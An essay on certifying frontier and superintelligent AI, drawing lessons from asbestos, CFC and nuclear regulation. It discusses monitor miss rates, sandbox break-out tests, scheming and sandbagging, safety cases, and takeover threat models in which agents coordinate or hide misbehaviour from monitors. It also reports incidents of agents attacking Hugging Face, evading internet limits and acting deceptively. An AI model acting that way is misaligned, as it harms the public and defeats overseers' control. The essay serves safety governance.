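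The chance of an undescribed danger would also change during the wait. Researchers would keep describing new mechanisms, as they did in 2025, and each one would move from the last column of the table to the middle one, because somebody could then test for it. But the systems would change too, and a superintelligence may have properties that no earlier system had. Scientists could not study those properties in advance, because they would have to give their verdict before the first superintelligence existed.

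The table's two columns also overlap. Subliminal learning was an undescribed mechanism, but it carried misalignment, a named danger, past a filter that developers might have relied on. Such a mechanism raises m without anybody noticing. The Antarctic ozone hole was also a mixed failure, and this may be the most likely kind for superintelligence. Scientists would be looking for the right outcome, but their tests would not cover how it came about.

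Finally, the weight of a consensus depends on why the dissenters reject it. A scientist who worries about deception can change her mind if someone produces a convincing test for it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that no human list of routes to harm can be complete, and another passed test would not resolve that worry. If 90 percent of experts agreed and the other 10 percent all held out for this reason, the agreement would be strong evidence about the named dangers but almost no evidence about any others. A legislature would miss this if it counted votes without asking the dissenters why they had not signed.

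## What certifiers must demand against known dangers

British officials made four mistakes with asbestos. They neglected its heaviest users, set an exposure limit based on only one of three diseases, assumed that ventilation worked, and relied on studies that ended too early. An AI certifier can turn each mistake into a demand on the developer. She should also insist that the people who gather the evidence don't profit from the answer, and that everyone agrees beforehand which results would end the approval.

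### Start with the heaviest users

In AI, the closest counterpart to the insulation worker is someone who gives a model long tasks and wide access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of the company's staff used a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

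Task length alone could explain much of this. A model that does something unauthorised once in every 1,000 steps will pass 99 out of 100 ten-step tests but misbehave in nearly two thirds of 1,000-step jobs. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real jobs, and built new ones from the failures it had seen.

A certifier would ask the developer to sort real use by job length, tool access and hours per user, and to report the failure rate at the top of each scale. An average over all users would be weak evidence, because a few thousand dangerous jobs could barely change it among millions of short questions. The best evidence would come from tests that copy the heaviest users' recorded jobs, and from every failure that staff noticed in their own work. For a harm such as flattery, the certifier would want to follow people who talk to the model for hours a day.

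### Every known harm on the list

A developer can exclude a known harm from its safety process through the criteria it sets. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three groups of capabilities qualified: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put undermining safeguards and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test) in a research category that lacked mature tests. It handled persuasion outside the framework.

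Any company has to set priorities, but a certifier shouldn't accept "measurable" as a condition for considering a danger, because that would let the developer leave out a danger just because nobody has a good test for it.

Defining hazards by the size of the harm causes a similar problem. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to safety analyses that consider only catastrophes, which one influential paper defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it can do that much harm, and who decides. A certifier would also get most of her data from small harms, and these matter because a fault that does little damage in one model may do a lot in a stronger one.

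She would therefore ask for a list of every harm that researchers, users or the developer's own staff have described. Each entry would need either a test result or a signed reason for leaving the harm untested, and a weak reason would count against approval. If the harms call for different limits, the strictest would apply.

### Controls as people really use them

OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

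This rule is sensible, but so was Britain's 1931 rule that employers must keep dust out of workroom air. A certifier would therefore want to know how many alerts came in last month, how long staff took to answer the slowest one, and how many planted violations the monitor missed. She could also run an unannounced drill on a Sunday night.

OpenAI does something similar for the systems that isolate its models during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out of those systems. That is the right kind of evidence, provided outsiders can see the results. A promise of better isolation is much weaker evidence. In September, weeks after OpenAI announced improvements to its isolation, an agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled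 As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### One failure in a million

Even a control that works well can let through a lot of harm if people use the model enough. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research cut a model's rate of *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Researchers usually measure such rates in situations designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably far lower.

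Suppose that customers run n tasks a day, that the model takes a harmful action in a fraction p of them, and that a monitor misses a fraction s of those actions. On average, the number that get through each day is

n × p × s

With 10 million tasks a day and a monitor that misses 1 percent of harmful actions, the results are as follows.

| Harmful actions per task (p) | Harmful actions per day | Missed by the monitor per day | Missed per year |
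|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 365,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 3,650 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.1 | About 37 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 0.001 | About 0.4 |

A developer could truthfully describe a model in the third row as safe 99.9999 percent of the time. Whether 37 missed actions a year are acceptable depends on what the actions are, since 37 deleted files would be a nuisance but 37 attacks on hospitals would be a national emergency.

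A certifier should set a limit on harms per year and approve the model only up to a stated volume of use. A tenfold increase in use cancels a tenfold reduction in harms per use, so the developer should have to apply again before exceeding the approved volume.

Testing for such low rates is also hard. By the rule of three, she would need about 3 million tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million. Customers would run that many tasks in about seven hours. Much of the evidence would have to come from closely monitored use that starts small and expands in stages.

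The average miss rate can mislead her too. A monitor that misses 1 percent of harmful actions might miss them at random, or it might catch 99 kinds of action every time and always miss the hundredth. Copies of a model share faults, so if one copy takes the hundredth kind of action, many others may do the same on the same day. She would need the monitor's results for each kind of action.

### After the next version comes out

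Managers of asbestos factories could blame cancers on conditions that no longer existed, and AI developers change their models much faster than factories changed their ventilation. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its instructions and was more deceptive than its predecessor, which had been out for less than a month. Any harm that takes a year to appear will probably come from a model the company has already replaced.

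*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen. A model could weaken a company's safety systems, or staff could rely on it so heavily that their own checks lapse, and a later model could then do the damage. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that misaligned models can also pass on their traits through training data. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI now recommends that developers be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects.

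Nobody knows how long these delays are, so a certifier can't fix a follow-up period as she could for lung cancer. She would ask the developer to keep every retired model and a record of which later models learned from it, and to count follow-up from first use, regardless of version number. Each year she could run the newest tests on the old models. If some that had passed turned out to be dangerous, she could estimate how often the earlier tests missed a danger, which is otherwise very hard to do.

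An approval also needs an expiry date. Barrett and colleagues point out that if a model stays below DeepMind's alert level, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the danger threshold. Meanwhile, its engineers are working to improve some of the abilities being tested, because they make the product more useful. The reviewers want a safety case to state what behaviour would make it invalid.

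### Claims, arguments and evidence

A developer who met all these demands would have thousands of pages of results, and would still need a safety case to explain why those results show that the system is safe. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them for the most advanced AI systems, both in companies' own decisions and in government regulation.

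A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent". *Evidence* is something people can check, such as the results of a test in which novices tried. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. This step is easy to skip, but it is needed because the novices might have failed either because the model knows too little or because they asked poor questions. Authors break a large claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each, and reviewers search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a step. In 2024 Anthropic thought a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

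The DeepMind case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Its top claim is that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

The claim follows if both premises are true. DeepMind based the first on published research and its own threat analysis, and the second on tests that stand in for the real abilities. Arguing from inability was a clever choice because DeepMind didn't have to show that the model has good aims, which is much harder.

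### Two reviews by safety engineers

Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week on the DeepMind case for three months. They published their review in April 2026.

| Kind of gap | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research |
| Claim | "Severe harm" had no definition |
| System | DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails |
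| Setting | "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Coverage | DeepMind's risk categories left out misuse combined with misalignment, and harm from mistakes or from several AI systems interacting |
| Theory | The cited sources did not establish the first premise |
| Evidence | The tests gave moderate support for claims about the tested tasks and weak support for claims about real use |
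| Organisation | The case relied on testing the product and gave no assurance about how the company develops and oversees it |

The first premise assumes that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers answered with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing the wrong code. Knight Capital is a poor example because its loss fell short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which was at least 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or a loss above $1 billion. But CrowdStrike's failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and one good counterexample is enough to refute a premise of this kind.

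None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to show that it was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias, and they had little contact with DeepMind, which may hold some of the missing documents. They praised the company for publishing the case and attributed the case's gaps to the state of the whole field. Reviewers cannot criticise what a developer does not publish, so a certifier should not take a lack of published criticism as a good sign.

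Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law in York, had published a broader critique in March. They argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the machine is scrapped. AI developers mostly write theirs at the end, to show that tests of a finished model found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with testing as only one step.

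They also found a published example that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. They warn that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

Certifiers should not ask for less when a developer has few design decisions to show. The developer could object that it trains a model on data and understands little of the result, but if that is right, certifiers should be less confident in the model's safety. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from other industries will be hard to apply to AI.

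### OpenAI's rules for its own training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

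The proposal includes several of the asbestos demands. Developers would track how often a model detects that it is being tested, and set thresholds that would block further progress. They would keep unalterable records of what agents did, and a serious alert could pause a run automatically (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible would also answer for incidents in their performance reviews, as IT之家 reports.

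The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not what happens when staff or customers use the model. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from there to the public. These steps improve on the practices that failed in July, but the vetoes belong to managers of a company that makes its money from releasing models. thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, though this would still keep the power inside OpenAI.

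### Who pays the evaluator

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that no evaluator should have other significant business with the company it assesses.

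The terms for METR are much better. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without permission, and Anthropic can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers what kind of material it cut and whether it agrees with the cuts, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

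Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, since banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is right about the workload, but a small team with deep access can still find things that outsiders don't know. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. METR's own team had not expected this, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But readers could not check all the reasoning, because the published version omitted some key findings, including the analysis of what might slow progress.

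OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

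Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an evaluator's access is less useful when employees are afraid to talk, because they often know which safeguards people ignore, as British slaughterhouse workers did with the rules on BSE.

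A certifier would therefore ask for evaluators who do no other work for the developer, choose what to examine, and can publish unfavourable results. An industry-wide levy could fund them, so that no company could threaten to replace them with more lenient evaluators. The certifier would also want a list of every request the developer refused.

All the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. Illinois has gone further with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first US state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) adds that the audit requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million and begins in January 2028. The state's attorney general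 can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the maximum first penalty would be about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Under the Illinois law, each company writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit confirms whether the company has followed that plan. This is the law's main weakness, because a company can follow a plan that doesn't work. In 1935 an auditor of this kind could have certified that a Rochdale mill met the official dust limit while its spinners were still falling ill. The law does make it harder for a company to publish a plan and ignore it. To find out whether the plan works, Illinois would also have to let auditors test the safeguards and criticise the plan itself.

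### Results that end the approval

Merewether and Price predicted that asbestosis would clearly decline within about ten years. Regulators could have made this a condition of using asbestos, with permission lapsing in 1941 unless examinations showed that few workers hired under the new rules had scarred lungs. Nobody set such a condition, so nobody had to reconsider, whatever later results showed.

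Each threshold for an AI system would need a number, someone outside the company to measure it, a statement of what must stop, and a rule about who may restart it. For example, an approval might lapse if evaluators found more than three unauthorised attempts to reach the internet in three months. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, doubt leads to a stop, and that feature is worth copying.

Developers mostly set their own thresholds, usually for what a model can do. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that government, academics and civil society should set and oversee these thresholds, since everyone bears the risk. The need for an outside judge became clearer in November, when Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

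At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before a model passed a preset level of capability. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that they want to base the levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the levels. A certifier couldn't withdraw an approval based on a number that only the developer can calculate, though perplexity may be useful for tracking progress.

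Fixed thresholds have drawbacks. Feakins and colleagues object to hardening safety cases into rigid standards, because the argument for safety should change as the system does. A certifier can accept this and still set a fixed threshold for withdrawal, as long as nobody moves it after seeing the result. A harder problem is that a limit on reported incidents gives a company a reason to report fewer of them. The certifier would need her own way of finding incidents, and would need to penalize a company more for hiding an incident than for having one.

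### Is ordinary regulation enough?

Certifiers of aircraft and medicines would recognize these demands, and some people think AI needs nothing more. A reply to Miotti in Persuasion argues that society has handled railways, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA with clear government standards and approval procedures that keep costs down. Its author accepts that AI can be dangerous and wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. But he rejects the idea of runaway superintelligence because he thinks intelligence is not a single measurable quantity, self-improvement levels off as nearly every real process does, and machines won't develop goals of their own. He also argues that a ban could lead to deaths, for example by delaying a universal vaccine.

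Even this moderate programme would go beyond what AI companies have asked for. OpenAI called for international safety standards in September but said these would not automatically create licences, compulsory pre-release reviews or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

The main objection to ordinary standards is that they presuppose a complete list of hazards. An aircraft inspector can check a wing for fatigue because earlier engineers learned that metal fatigues and worked out how to test for it. CFCs, by contrast, would have passed any ordinary approval procedure of the 1930s because their danger was not yet known. Feakins and colleagues note that AI has no settled view of which hazards a developer must consider and no established standards from which to derive detailed requirements. thezvi has a similar worry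 about OpenAI's proposal, which relies on developers to list the remaining risks.

A defender of ordinary regulation could fairly answer that aviation never had a complete list of hazards either. Its engineers filled the gaps by studying accidents, including the 1988 one over Hawaii, and flying became very safe. This worked because each accident killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine and time to change the rules. The same approach probably suits most present AI systems. It would suit superintelligence only if people could recover from the first serious failure.

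The Persuasion article gives two unconvincing reasons for expecting that they could. Self-improvement may well level off, but it could do so far above human ability. The article also calls modern AI unusually transparent because users can click to read a chatbot's reasoning. But OpenAI distinguishes models that state an intention to cheat in their reasoning from models that leave it out, and has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

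## What certifiers must demand against dangers nobody has described

A certifier can't ask a developer to test for a danger nobody has described, but she can ask how bad a surprise could be, how soon somebody would notice it, and whether people could then undo it. Several industries already have protections that address these questions. They would help a great deal with ordinary AI products, but each has a weakness, and superintelligence would expose most of those weaknesses.

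### Traits that make any surprise worse

The European Environment Agency argues that people had grounds to suspect CFCs from the start, even if they knew nothing about chlorine and ozone. The gases were artificial and new. Chemists knew they were long-lived, so they would spread everywhere, and they and any problem they caused would take many years to go away. The agency adds that the scale of a possible hazard also matters because there is only one planet to experiment on.

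Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, mentions similar criteria for deciding which bare possibilities deserve serious attention: whether the technology is new, whether its effects lack clear limits in space or time, and whether it interferes with a complex system in balance. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but it meets none of these criteria, unlike filling the atmosphere with a new and nearly indestructible gas, which meets all three.

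| Trait | CFCs | DES | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent | Yes, for decades | Little, since the body breaks it down | Probably, since copies can outlast any one machine |
| Spreads widely | Yes, through the air | No, only patients and their children | Yes, if copies reach the internet |
| Hard to reverse | Yes, nobody can collect the gas | Yes, for those exposed | Perhaps impossible, if the system resists |

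The DES column shows that a certifier who screened for these traits would still miss some disasters. A drug can severely harm the people who take it even if it doesn't last or spread.

The certifier also needs a sensible response when a product has all four traits. If she had rejected CFCs outright in 1935, families would have kept refrigerators that used poisonous gas. She could instead have approved CFCs for sealed refrigerators and refused them for spray cans until somebody had measured where the gas went. The agency's claim for screening is modest. It expects that eliminating chemicals that persist and build up in living things would make future surprises smaller and less serious.

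Any design for superintelligence, safe or dangerous, would have every trait in the table. The screen would therefore justify extra protections but would not help anyone choose between designs.

In *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013) found that a chemical can threaten the whole planet only if three conditions hold at once. The chemical disrupts a vital Earth process in a way nobody knows about, nobody discovers the disruption until it is a global problem, and nobody can readily reverse it. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014) applied these conditions to individual chemicals in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*.

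Because all three conditions must hold, preventing any one of them is enough. Nobody can screen for an unknown effect, but regulators can try to discover problems while they are still local, and can refuse products whose effects they could not reverse. Persson and colleagues therefore proposed looking for chemicals that travel far and do lasting damage.

Some of the same researchers argued in 2022 that the world had already passed a safe limit for new chemicals, because industry was releasing them faster than anyone could assess them. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary*, replied that this measures society's capacity for screening and does not show where the planet's limit lies. He is right, though he also thinks the world has probably passed that limit. Screening capacity is still what matters to a certifier, because if AI companies release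 new models faster than evaluators can examine them, she can slow approvals without knowing where the danger begins.

### Releasing a little at a time

Developers can catch some problems early by giving a product to a few people, watching what happens and then admitting more. By the rule of three, n users without harm suggest a rate of harm of at most about 3/n. If a certifier then admits k times as many users, the number of cases to expect among them is at most about

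(3/n) × kn = 3k

The number of cases of an unforeseen harm she risks before she can react depends only on how many times larger each stage is than the last. Doubling the number of users risks about 6 cases, and multiplying it by ten risks about 30. A jump from 1,000 users to 10 million could mean 30,000 cases.

This assumes that the harm appears promptly. If a developer doubles its users every month and the harm takes a year to appear, the developer will have 4,096 times as many users by the time the first group falls ill. Each stage has to last longer than the delay, which is unknown for a harm that nobody has described.

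Staged release can also fail because some harms hardly exist below a certain scale. For example, a regulator who let CFC production grow in cautious steps would have seen little ozone loss over Antarctica until the chlorine was already in the air. AI might pose a similar danger, one that arises only when AI agents do most of the trading in a market and begin reacting to one another.

Stopping at the right stage is of little use if the developer can't also go back. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it controlled the computers the model ran on. A company that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't do this, because anyone may have kept a copy. Before each expansion, a certifier should ask the developer to rehearse a complete withdrawal and report how long it took and what stopped working. If withdrawing the product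 would leave hospitals unable to admit patients, it is already too hard to reverse.

### The first critical try

Staged release works only if people survive the first serious failure. Yudkowsky thinks that with superintelligence they won't, and he calls the point where they must succeed without a second chance the *first critical try*. In their book, he and Soares describe the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after", a passage Adler quotes in his review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "After" begins when an AI system becomes strong enough to kill everyone and to stop people from changing its goals, so they can no longer recover from a mistake.

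Slower progress would not close this gap. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that developers would still have to apply lessons from failures they could observe to a system whose failure would kill them.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, finds the idea of a critical try useful but slippery. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. So the lack of a second chance is alarming only when failure is reasonably likely.

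Carlsmith defines the critical moment as the point when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose to do, because people can no longer rely on them being too weak to succeed. He distinguishes four versions of this moment and warns that people may not know when it has come.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How people might prevent or delay this situation |
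|---|---|---|
| One AI agent alone | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single agent |
| Several agents together | They all try, and coordinate | Block their means of coordinating, and rely less on AI agents to restrain other agents |
| Many agents separately, in a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Very difficult, since blocking communication is not enough |
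| Many agents separately, over a long time | They seek power one after another | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people have a plausible chance of preventing any single agent from becoming strong enough to win. Stopping groups of agents is harder, because people will probably need some powerful agents to restrain the others. The attack on Hugging Face by agents supposedly isolated from one another makes this worry more concrete.

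He doesn't accept that a critical try is hopeless. The first Moon landing was one, and it succeeded because engineers had learned enough from similar but less dangerous work. AI developers can also learn from failures that don't kill everyone, such as a system caught trying to take control. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy along these lines for early systems with roughly human-level general ability. Developers would give top priority to safeguards for detecting and correcting a misaligned model, even if they had not learned to build an aligned one reliably.

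This seems sensible for systems that people can still correct. The main disagreement is whether the lessons would carry over to stronger ones. Apollo crews flew around the Moon before anyone landed, but a misaligned AI system, unlike the Moon, might behave differently to mislead people, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A certifier should therefore ask the developer which experience with weaker systems supports each claim about the stronger one, and why it would still apply once the system could succeed in taking control from people.

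### Keeping the odd readings

People need to know what was normal to notice an unexpected change. The European Environment Agency quotes a conclusion from the history of TBT ship paint that baseline studies are often underrated but vital for detecting harmful trends early. It also points out that researchers found the Antarctic ozone loss during general research done for another purpose, and it considers this hardly reassuring about deliberate monitoring.

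An AI certifier could ask for thousands of measurements before release and throughout use, including some with no obvious connection to danger, such as electricity use, how often employees overrule the model, and how many faults appear in software customers write with it. The developer would have to keep every reading, however absurd it looked, because NASA could confirm the ozone hole from its satellite only by going back to old readings that had looked wrong.

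A system like this would produce many false alarms. Suppose the developer takes 10,000 measurements a day and investigates any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the readings follow the usual bell curve, 0.27 percent of them will be that far out by chance. That makes 27 false alarms a day, or nearly 10,000 a year, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

Looking for repeated outliers makes false alarms much rarer. If chance variations on different days are independent, the probability that a particular measurement will be this far out on three given days in a row is 0.0027³, or about 1 in 50 million. Across all 10,000 measurements, that would happen about once in 14 years. The low ozone readings over Antarctica came back every spring, so a routine that checked for repeated outliers would have had a good chance of finding them.

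Companies also have to let outsiders see the data. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2026) warns that manufacturers may distribute a new substance worldwide long before anyone detects it, and lists business secrecy and limited monitoring among the obstacles to assessing it. AI companies also keep much of their usage data secret.

A baseline is a good defence against a harm that doesn't react to being watched, such as a gas. But a superintelligence that understood the monitoring and wanted to hide something could keep every reading normal.

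### Paying people to look elsewhere

Most AI safety tests cover dangers that somebody has already defined. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 *benchmarks*, standard sets of tests for comparing models, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*

| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, using tests fixed in advance | 170 | 81% |
| New examples of risks that researchers expect but don't fully understand | 33 | 16% |
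| Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 | 2% |
| Behaviour that nobody anticipated | 2 | 1% |

One of the two in the last row had language models write the tests, and the other let several models interact. Researchers can therefore find unexpected behaviour if they look for it, but few do. Part of the imbalance is unavoidable, because a benchmark needs a way to score answers and nobody can write a scoring rule for a failure they haven't imagined. Yu and colleagues recommend more open-ended exploration and want every benchmark to state which risks it leaves out, which only about a third do now.

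Environmental researchers also concentrate on known hazards. In the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, Philippe Grandjean reports on articles in 78 journals from 2000 to 2009. The ten most studied chemicals were all metals, counting arsenic as one. In that decade, 5,876 articles had titles naming one of seven substances from the agency's first collection of disasters, including asbestos and PCBs. These made up 40 percent of all such articles since 1899, although the dangers had been notorious for years. An American study in the 1980s had found that 78 percent of the most heavily produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity data, and later checks showed little improvement.

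Scientists have good reasons to repeat and refine earlier work, so a certifier will probably get a search for new dangers only if somebody pays for one. She could require the developer to fund teams from several disciplines whose only job is to find reasons the developer's safety argument might be wrong. An economist, a biologist and a locksmith would probably think of different reasons. The agency also recommends using the knowledge of lay people. A nurse who works with the system every night may notice something its designers never consider.

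Two independent teams can even give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, and that 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it is equally good at finding all flaws, its 15 are also half of the total, so the estimate is

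20 × 15 / 10 = 30 flaws

The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, which leaves about 5 still to find. If they had found 14 flaws in common, the estimated total would have been about 21, and they would have found all of them.

That second result could be badly misleading. Teams with the same training tend to find the same flaws, so their results overlap and the search looks complete. And no estimate of this kind covers flaws that neither team could have found, which a superintelligence would be best at exploiting.

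### Proofs and what people understand

Some researchers hope to give mathematical guarantees about AI systems instead of relying on tests. They would describe the system and its surroundings in a formal model, list the states that must never occur, and prove that nothing the system can do within the model leads to any of them.

Unlike a test, a proof covers every move the rules allow, including moves no human would think of. If mathematicians have proved that a chess position is a draw with correct play, even Stockfish can't win it against someone who plays correctly. But the proof holds only if both players follow the rules, so it gives no protection against an opponent who bribes the referee.

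To apply a guarantee to the real world, people must also know that the model leaves out nothing important, and the proof can't establish this because it starts from the model. For the circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers, engineers could have modelled the components correctly and proved that it would never oscillate, but it would still have oscillated on their bench. The list of forbidden states can also be incomplete, as the list of harms from CFCs was.

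Every safety argument has to simplify, so the people who rely on it should know what the simplifications are. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers look for the simplifications in a developer's argument and check that each is "true enough" for the decision.

They also want to test whether decision-makers understand what they approve. Companies now approve systems under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write the documents, so a well-written safety case no longer shows that anybody understands it. Under their method, a manager who approves a system first signs a statement that she understands the decision, how others have framed it, the safety argument and the system in its setting. She must then demonstrate that understanding by explaining the material, reasoning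 with it, predicting what would happen in new situations, challenging it and revising it.

The most useful part of the method for undescribed dangers is a register of what she does not understand and whether it matters. An unforeseen mechanism is more likely to involve something on that list than something she can explain. The method also treats unease as a clue that the argument may contain a flaw.

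Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI system to write its software, and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against superintelligence. They found that it could be applied to both, and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to improve the design. Nobody has yet taken the tests they devised for decision-makers, so it is unclear whether a busy executive would pass or whether passing would improve decisions. A good chemist in 1935 could have passed any examination on CFCs, but an honest register of gaps in his understanding might have included the question of where the gas ends up.

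### Barriers that work whatever the cause

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilistic risk assessment widely, but it acknowledges that the method's main weakness is incompleteness, because analysts can't identify every threat (NRC, 1999). It therefore also requires *defence in depth*, a series of barriers designed so that if one fails, another still protects the public. For example, a strong building around a reactor can hold in radioactive gas even if the core melts for a reason nobody predicted.

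*The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, by advisers to the NRC, describes a "rationalist" view in which barriers compensate for whatever the risk analysis got wrong or left out. Ideally, a plant would rely more on barriers when the analysis is less certain. On this view, superintelligence would need more of them than any reactor. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) notes that people have not always used or defined "defence in depth" consistently. A developer could easily claim to have it, so a certifier should ask what each barrier would stop and what could defeat several at once.

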